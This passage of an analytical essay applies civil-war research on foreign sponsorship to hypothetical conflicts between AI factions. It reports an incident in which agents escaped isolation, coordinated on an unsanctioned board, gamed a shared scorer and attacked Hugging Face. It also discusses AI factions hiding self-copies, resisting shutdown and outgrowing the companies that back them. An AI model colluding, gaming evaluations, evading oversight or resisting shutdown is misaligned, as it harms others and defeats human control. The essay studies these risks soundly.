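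Conflict escalated to civil war in 52 percent of the pairs in which the group had a foreign sponsor (169 of 328) and 10 percent of those in which it did not (91 of 946). But sponsors may choose groups that would have escalated anyway. For example, groups with a political wing or experienced fighters were more likely to find a sponsor and were probably also better able to sustain a war.

To separate the two explanations, Rubin and Malone first build a model that predicts civil war from the traits that predict sponsorship, then add sponsorship to it. They measure accuracy as the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen group that reached civil war than to a randomly chosen group that did not. Adding sponsorship raises accuracy only from 0.897 to 0.921, so they conclude that sponsorship is probably not critical.

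The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Adding sponsorship to the model removes almost a quarter of the remaining ranking errors and lowers a standard measure of misfit by about 91 points, where a drop of four would usually count as significant. The paper nevertheless says that the fit does not improve significantly. A factor can also have a large effect but add little to a prediction that is already good. Smoking, for example, might add little to a model that already included the state of a patient's lungs.

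Rubin and Malone's data record whether a group ever had a sponsor, but not when the support began. They cite another data set in which 45 of the 126 sponsored groups that fought civil wars received foreign support only after the fighting had caused more than 25 deaths. In those cases, the war may have attracted the sponsor, rather than the sponsor helping to cause the war. The study leaves both possibilities open, and dates of first support would do more to settle the question than more data on group traits.

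### Sudan

In Sudan, one foreign backer has withdrawn and several new ones have arrived. Fearon and Laitin's random sample included the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, which began in 2003. They thought balanced foreign support was helping to sustain it, with China and Russia supplying the government while Chad's president owed a debt to one of the rebel groups. After Chad and Sudan agreed in 2010 to stop supporting each other's rebels, that group lost its refuge and much of its strength, but fighting in Darfur continued.

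The militias that Sudan's government had armed in Darfur later grew into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation with its own income from gold. In April 2023 the RSF and the regular army went to war over control of the state. Egypt supported the army, which also obtained drones from Iran and Turkey. UN investigators described reports that the United Arab Emirates was arming the RSF as credible, but the Emirates deny arming it. The army recaptured the capital, Khartoum, in March 2025, and in October the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur.

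This conflict fits the prediction that support on this scale for both sides leads to a long war in which neither collapses. But it is a poor test, because both sides began with large forces and their own money and might have fought for years without foreign help. Deliveries are covert and pass through neighbouring countries, so researchers also lack clear dates for when support started or grew, and have little to compare with the movement of the front.

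## What the findings imply for conflicts between AI factions

An AI faction is a group of AI systems, with or without human leaders, that acts together against another group over resources or control. No war between AI factions has happened, so there are no data on how outside support would affect one. Research on civil wars can only suggest mechanisms, and each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI factions.

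### Factions and their possible backers

In a hypothetical conflict, two groups of AI systems contest a set of data centres that one group runs and the other claims. Each can revoke the other's access, cut its network links, copy itself onto more machines, win over human staff or go to court. Outsiders then take sides. A cloud company lends one group processors, a state gives it cheap electricity, and a court abroad refuses to order its shutdown. A rival developer sends the other group money and a stronger model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The groups could also contest an institution, such as a bank run largely by AI systems, and their backers could themselves be groups of AI systems.

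A conflict between AI factions requires agents that can act as a group. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But the agents all aimed to fool the same automated scorer, and no rival group of agents opposed them, so the incident is evidence of collective action but not of factional conflict.

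Kinds of support differ in whether the backer can withdraw them and whether the other side can tell what they are for.

| Support | Closest equivalent in a civil war | Can the backer take it back? | Can the opponent judge its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Money | Yes, at once, if the backer runs the machines | Hardly |
| Energy | Fuel | Yes | Partly, since it only helps a faction that has machines |
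| Money | Money | Only future payments | Hardly |
| Model weights | Weapons and training | No, once the faction has copied them | Partly, if the opponent can test the same model |
| Legal shelter | Bases across the border | Yes, though courts may be slow | Mostly |

### Which mechanisms might carry over

A backer that pays for the fighting narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept. For this to happen between AI factions, they must weigh gains against losses, and a backer must be able to make up for their losses. The second condition may hold better than it does in civil wars, where money cannot bring back dead fighters, because borrowed processors can replace seized ones and a faction can restart a deleted system from a saved copy. The effect would be weaker if the main danger of fighting were that humans would shut down both factions, because a backer could not make up for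 that loss.

Temporary support causes wars when the recipient expects to be weaker once it ends. Computing power fits this pattern because a provider can withdraw it in seconds. But a faction that uses borrowed processors to train a better model keeps the model after the loan ends. It then has less reason to fight before the loan ends, but its opponent has more reason to attack before the training is finished. A gift of model weights is permanent, so it gives only the opponent a reason to attack early.

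Anderson's argument about rival backers applies only if they fear a direct clash and know roughly what would provoke one. In a civil war, backers can usually keep the fighting away from their own territory. But an AI faction may run inside its backer's data centres, in which case its opponent cannot attack it without attacking the backer. Two nuclear powers might therefore restrain their clients even more than the superpowers did in Angola. Two companies would have less to fear from each other and might keep adding support until a regulator stopped them.

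A backer with an independent agenda can block a settlement only if it gains from the conflict, loses little by it and has the means to keep it going. All three conditions are plausible in a conflict between AI factions. A company might want to keep a competitor's systems busy, or a state might want to learn how another country's systems fight. The backer also loses little by lending spare processors, because it cannot store unused computing time. Its power over a settlement depends on whether its client could get processors elsewhere, because a faction that can rent them on the open market can ignore a backer that tells it to fight on.

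Computing power, like money, is also fungible. A faction can use it to defend its systems, search for weaknesses in the opponent's, train a new model or earn income, and outsiders may struggle to tell these uses apart. If Sawyer and colleagues are right that uncertainty about fungible aid keeps governments fighting, it should have the same effect on an AI faction that cannot see what its opponent is running. However, a provider can measure how much computing a client uses and could report it to the other side, whereas cash is hard to trace once a rebel leader has it.

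War is more likely when one side counts on outside help and the other doubts that it will come. An AI faction might look to the company that built it, a friendly state, or copies of itself elsewhere for help. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents may often deal with others built on the same model, and that some decision theorists think an agent in this position should expect the other to choose as it does. A faction might therefore count on its copies much as a minority counts on ethnic kin across the border. But an opponent built on the same model could probably predict the copies' choice equally well. If both sides have the same expectation, it changes the terms of a deal but need not lead to war.

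Expectations about what an outside backer will do could matter more in conflicts between AI factions than in civil wars, because AI factions could act faster. The agents in the July incident set up their message board and attacked Hugging Face within a few days. A conflict that fast could be over before a parliament or a company's board had decided whether to intervene, and most of the backer's influence would then come from what the factions had expected it to do.

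### A loan that lasts as long as the dispute

Suppose faction A runs data centres worth 100 and faction B claims them. If they fight, B takes everything with probability 0.4, and each side loses 15 in damaged systems and lost work. Fighting is worth 40 − 15 = 25 to B and 60 − 15 = 45 to A. Both sides would prefer any settlement that gives B between 25 and 55 to fighting.

Now a cloud company lends B computing power for as long as the dispute lasts. If B expects the loan to be worth 20 in all, it will not settle for less than 45, so only deals between 45 and 55 remain. If B expects it to be worth 35, it will not settle for less than 60, and no deal is possible because A will give up at most 55. If this larger loan also raises B's chance of winning to 0.5, B's minimum and A's maximum both rise by 10, so B still wants 5 more than A will give up.

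The effect disappears if the company promises B the same computing power whether or not B settles, as it does with any subsidy that continues in peacetime. At the original odds, the range is again 25 to 55.

A loan tied to a dispute can also prolong it without any fighting. Suppose the loan is worth 5 a month to B, and B spends 1 a month pressing its claim in court and in negotiations. The uncertainty costs A 3 a month because A cannot plan ahead. Leaving aside the data centres themselves, ending the dispute would cost B 4 a month and save A only 3, so A would have to pay more for B's agreement than it would save. B would have settled if it had had a different kind of backer, but an observer might conclude that it was unusually stubborn.

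The example assumes that B values computing power for its own sake or for what B can do with it. An AI faction that follows a narrow instruction, such as recovering the data centres for their legal owner, might value the loan only for its use in the dispute. The loan would then change B's chance of winning without giving B a reason to delay.

### How AI factions differ from rebels and governments

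#### Promises that the other side can read

The commitment problem might be less severe for AI systems, because one program can in principle read another's code before deciding what to do. A rebel leader has no equivalent way to show a government what he will do after a peace deal. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If each player submits a program that cooperates only with an identical program, both get 2. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect, and a player can get at most 1 against a defector. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

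The idea is fragile in practice. Comparing code word for word fails if the two programs differ in even one harmless line, and analysing what the other program will do is harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes an early tournament in which such analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models have since become better at it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

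Those programs are short, however, while an AI faction's behaviour would depend on billions of weights that nobody can read in the same way. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a player may be unable to inspect all of an opponent's code, or the opponent may change it after the inspection. A faction that showed its code to an enemy could also reveal how to attack it. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical uses.

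A system that can bind itself to keep a peace deal can also bind itself to carry out a threat, which could make conflict worse. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a Soviet system, often called Dead Hand, designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could not order one. They also warn that each side may rush to commit itself before the other does, leaving the two with incompatible commitments. Similarly, a backer that committed itself to automatic support could not withdraw it if its client behaved recklessly.

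AI factions might also settle by simulating the war with a program they both trust, then letting a random draw, weighted by each side's simulated chance of winning, decide who gets the data centres. In the example without a loan, a 40 percent chance of everything is worth 40 to B, more than the 25 it expects from fighting. But if B lost the draw, it would still have its forces and could still expect 25 from fighting, so the factions would need some way to bind themselves to the outcome of the draw.

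The two factions could remove this problem by merging. They would build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their aims, hand everything over to it and shut themselves down. Neither would then have a separate force to break the deal with. But both would first have to check that the successor was what it appeared to be, which raises the same inspection problem.

#### Copies, disarmament and survival

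Observers can count the rifles that rebels hand over, but an AI faction that deletes a model cannot prove that no copy remains. Monitors might do better to count processors and measure electricity use, since machines are harder to hide than files. Even then, a disarmed faction that regained access to machines could restart its saved copies within hours, while rebels need months to recruit and train. A faction that can recover this quickly has less to fear from disarming, but its opponent has less reason to feel safe.

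Hidden copies could also help keep the peace. In Fearon and Laitin's model, power-sharing can last if the loser is too hard to eliminate, and copies scattered across the world's computers would be at least as hard to root out as rebels in the mountains.

Losing may also be less bad for an AI system than for a rebel. In one earlier example, cutting the loser's suffering by a third was enough to make both sides try to share power. If a defeated system could expect its opponent to store it safely and perhaps run it again later, it might have less reason to fight to the end. But this depends on the system's goals. A system that aims to complete some task gains nothing from years in storage, and may resist being switched off as hard as any rebel resists execution. Another might not resist even deletion, provided that a different system carried on its work.

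#### Backers weaker than their clients

Most civil-war research assumes that the backer is stronger than its client, or at least controls something the client cannot take. This may not hold for AI factions. A company could lend processors to AI systems that understand its network better than its own engineers do, and then find that it can neither take the processors back nor influence how the systems use them.

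Some of the mechanisms also depend on a strong backer. A weak backer that feared a rival backer could not restrain its client, and its own agenda would matter little if it could not block a deal. Threatening to withdraw support would also have little effect. The roles in expected rescue might even reverse, with a small state taking risks because it expects a powerful AI faction to protect it.

### Experiments with language models

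Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises and bargaining games, and some of the results are relevant to these mechanisms. The models do not form factions in these experiments, and newer models may behave differently.

The results on deadlines are relevant to temporary support. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin 2026), models chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in an attack. When they knew it had exactly ten periods, every game did, after fewer than two peaceful periods on average. The usual explanation is that restraint has no future reward in the last period, so each side expects an attack then and has no reason to wait in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the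 first.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found something similar in simulated nuclear crises between pairs of models. GPT-5.2 avoided escalation and lost every game without a deadline, but with a deadline it was willing to use nuclear weapons and won 75 percent of its games. This suggests that a faction that seems peaceful could act differently when its support is about to run out. The evidence is indirect, because the deadline in both studies was the end of the game, not the departure of a backer. Payne's deadline games also largely used different crises from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

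In Chupilkin's game, adding a third player raised the share of games that ended in an attack from 65 to 81.3 percent. But the third player was another possible attacker rather than a backer, and more players means more chances for someone to attack. If each model were as likely to attack as before and they chose independently, the extra player alone could raise the share to as much as 79 percent. The result therefore gives little reason to think that the models became more aggressive.

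The study closest to outside support is *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), in which eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in the dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion, and the United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of games. NATO and Canada could support Denmark, and the paper predicts more escalation when Russia acts as a spoiler. But a spoiler that weakens a coalition is different from a backer that supplies one side, and the models' training data probably includes a great deal about this dispute.

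Other experiments test whether models keep agreements. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate freely and can break their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a game in which the model playing France invaded Italy, played by a weaker model, even though Italy had kept all its agreements. Players can also support each other's attacks, but this case study does not isolate the effect of such outside backing.

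Payne's comparison of three games, each between two copies of the same model, does not support the reported finding that belief in each other's threats sped up escalation. Two copies of Claude, which kept their word fairly reliably, crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4, while two copies of the less reliable Gemini crossed it on turn 1. The finding, if true, would be bad news for anyone who hopes that credible AI systems will keep the peace.

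There is better evidence that institutions help. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-off games where mutual cooperation would have left them all better off. They cooperated much more when they could sign contracts with payments attached or let a neutral mediator act for them. This matches Walter's finding that parties to a civil war settle more readily when an outsider guarantees the deal. But the experiment enforced the contracts automatically, and warring factions lack such enforcement.

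Governments may also ask AI systems whether to become backers. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to advise states in scenarios that included covert support for a regime or for rebels. All seven favoured some intervention, and even the most cautious, GPT-4o, recommended staying out only 28.6 percent of the time when a middle option was also available. But the scenarios also covered disaster relief and humanitarian aid, so the overall figures are weak evidence of how readily the models would advise a government to arm rebels.

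None of these experiments varies the aid that an outsider gives one side and measures what both sides then demand. This may be partly because most games between language models have only two or three players, which, as *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes, leaves little room to study coalitions. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Two models could bargain over computing power while a third offered one of them help, and researchers could vary whether the help stopped once they reached a settlement and whether the opponent could see it. This would show how the models play the game, though real factions with more at stake might behave differently.

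### Implications for outside powers

If AI factions respond to costs as the bargaining models assume, a backer that wants a settlement should not make its support depend on the dispute continuing. It could promise the same computing power for a year after a deal. The main objection is moral hazard, because other groups would learn that they can obtain processors by starting a dispute. The recipient could also spend the year preparing for the next fight.

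If uncertainty about strength is the larger obstacle, backers should give aid whose use the other side can check. For example, limits and monitoring could be built into the processors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that such hardware could make arms control easier by letting a country prove that it is keeping its promises without revealing its secrets. But the paper also raises the question of how anyone could be sure that a large fleet of civilian drones would not quickly become a military one. The same doubt applies to AI systems that do office work but could quickly be switched to attacking networks.

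An outside power that intends to stay out of a dispute could try to convince both factions of its intention beforehand, so that neither gambles on its help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the related problem of how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to overpower them. It describes two methods, which are sending signals that require sacrifices an insincere country would not make and taking steps that remove the option. A cloud company might remove its option to intervene, for example, by signing contracts that commit all its spare processors to other customers. The objection is that if the promise to stay out is credible, the stronger faction also learns that nobody will stop it.

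If backers on both sides are prolonging a conflict, they could agree to cut their support together, as the superpowers did in Angola in 1991. But Angola's two sides later paid for the war themselves, and AI factions may find it even easier to replace a backer, since they can sell their work and use the money to rent processors. A joint withdrawal would then achieve little unless cloud companies also refused to rent to either faction.

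If the fear of disarming keeps the factions from settling, an outsider could guarantee the safety of whichever side gives up its machines first. The guarantor would need to detect hidden copies and be strong enough to punish either faction. If the factions were much more capable than any human institution, perhaps only another AI system could do this, and both sides would have to decide whether to trust its promises.
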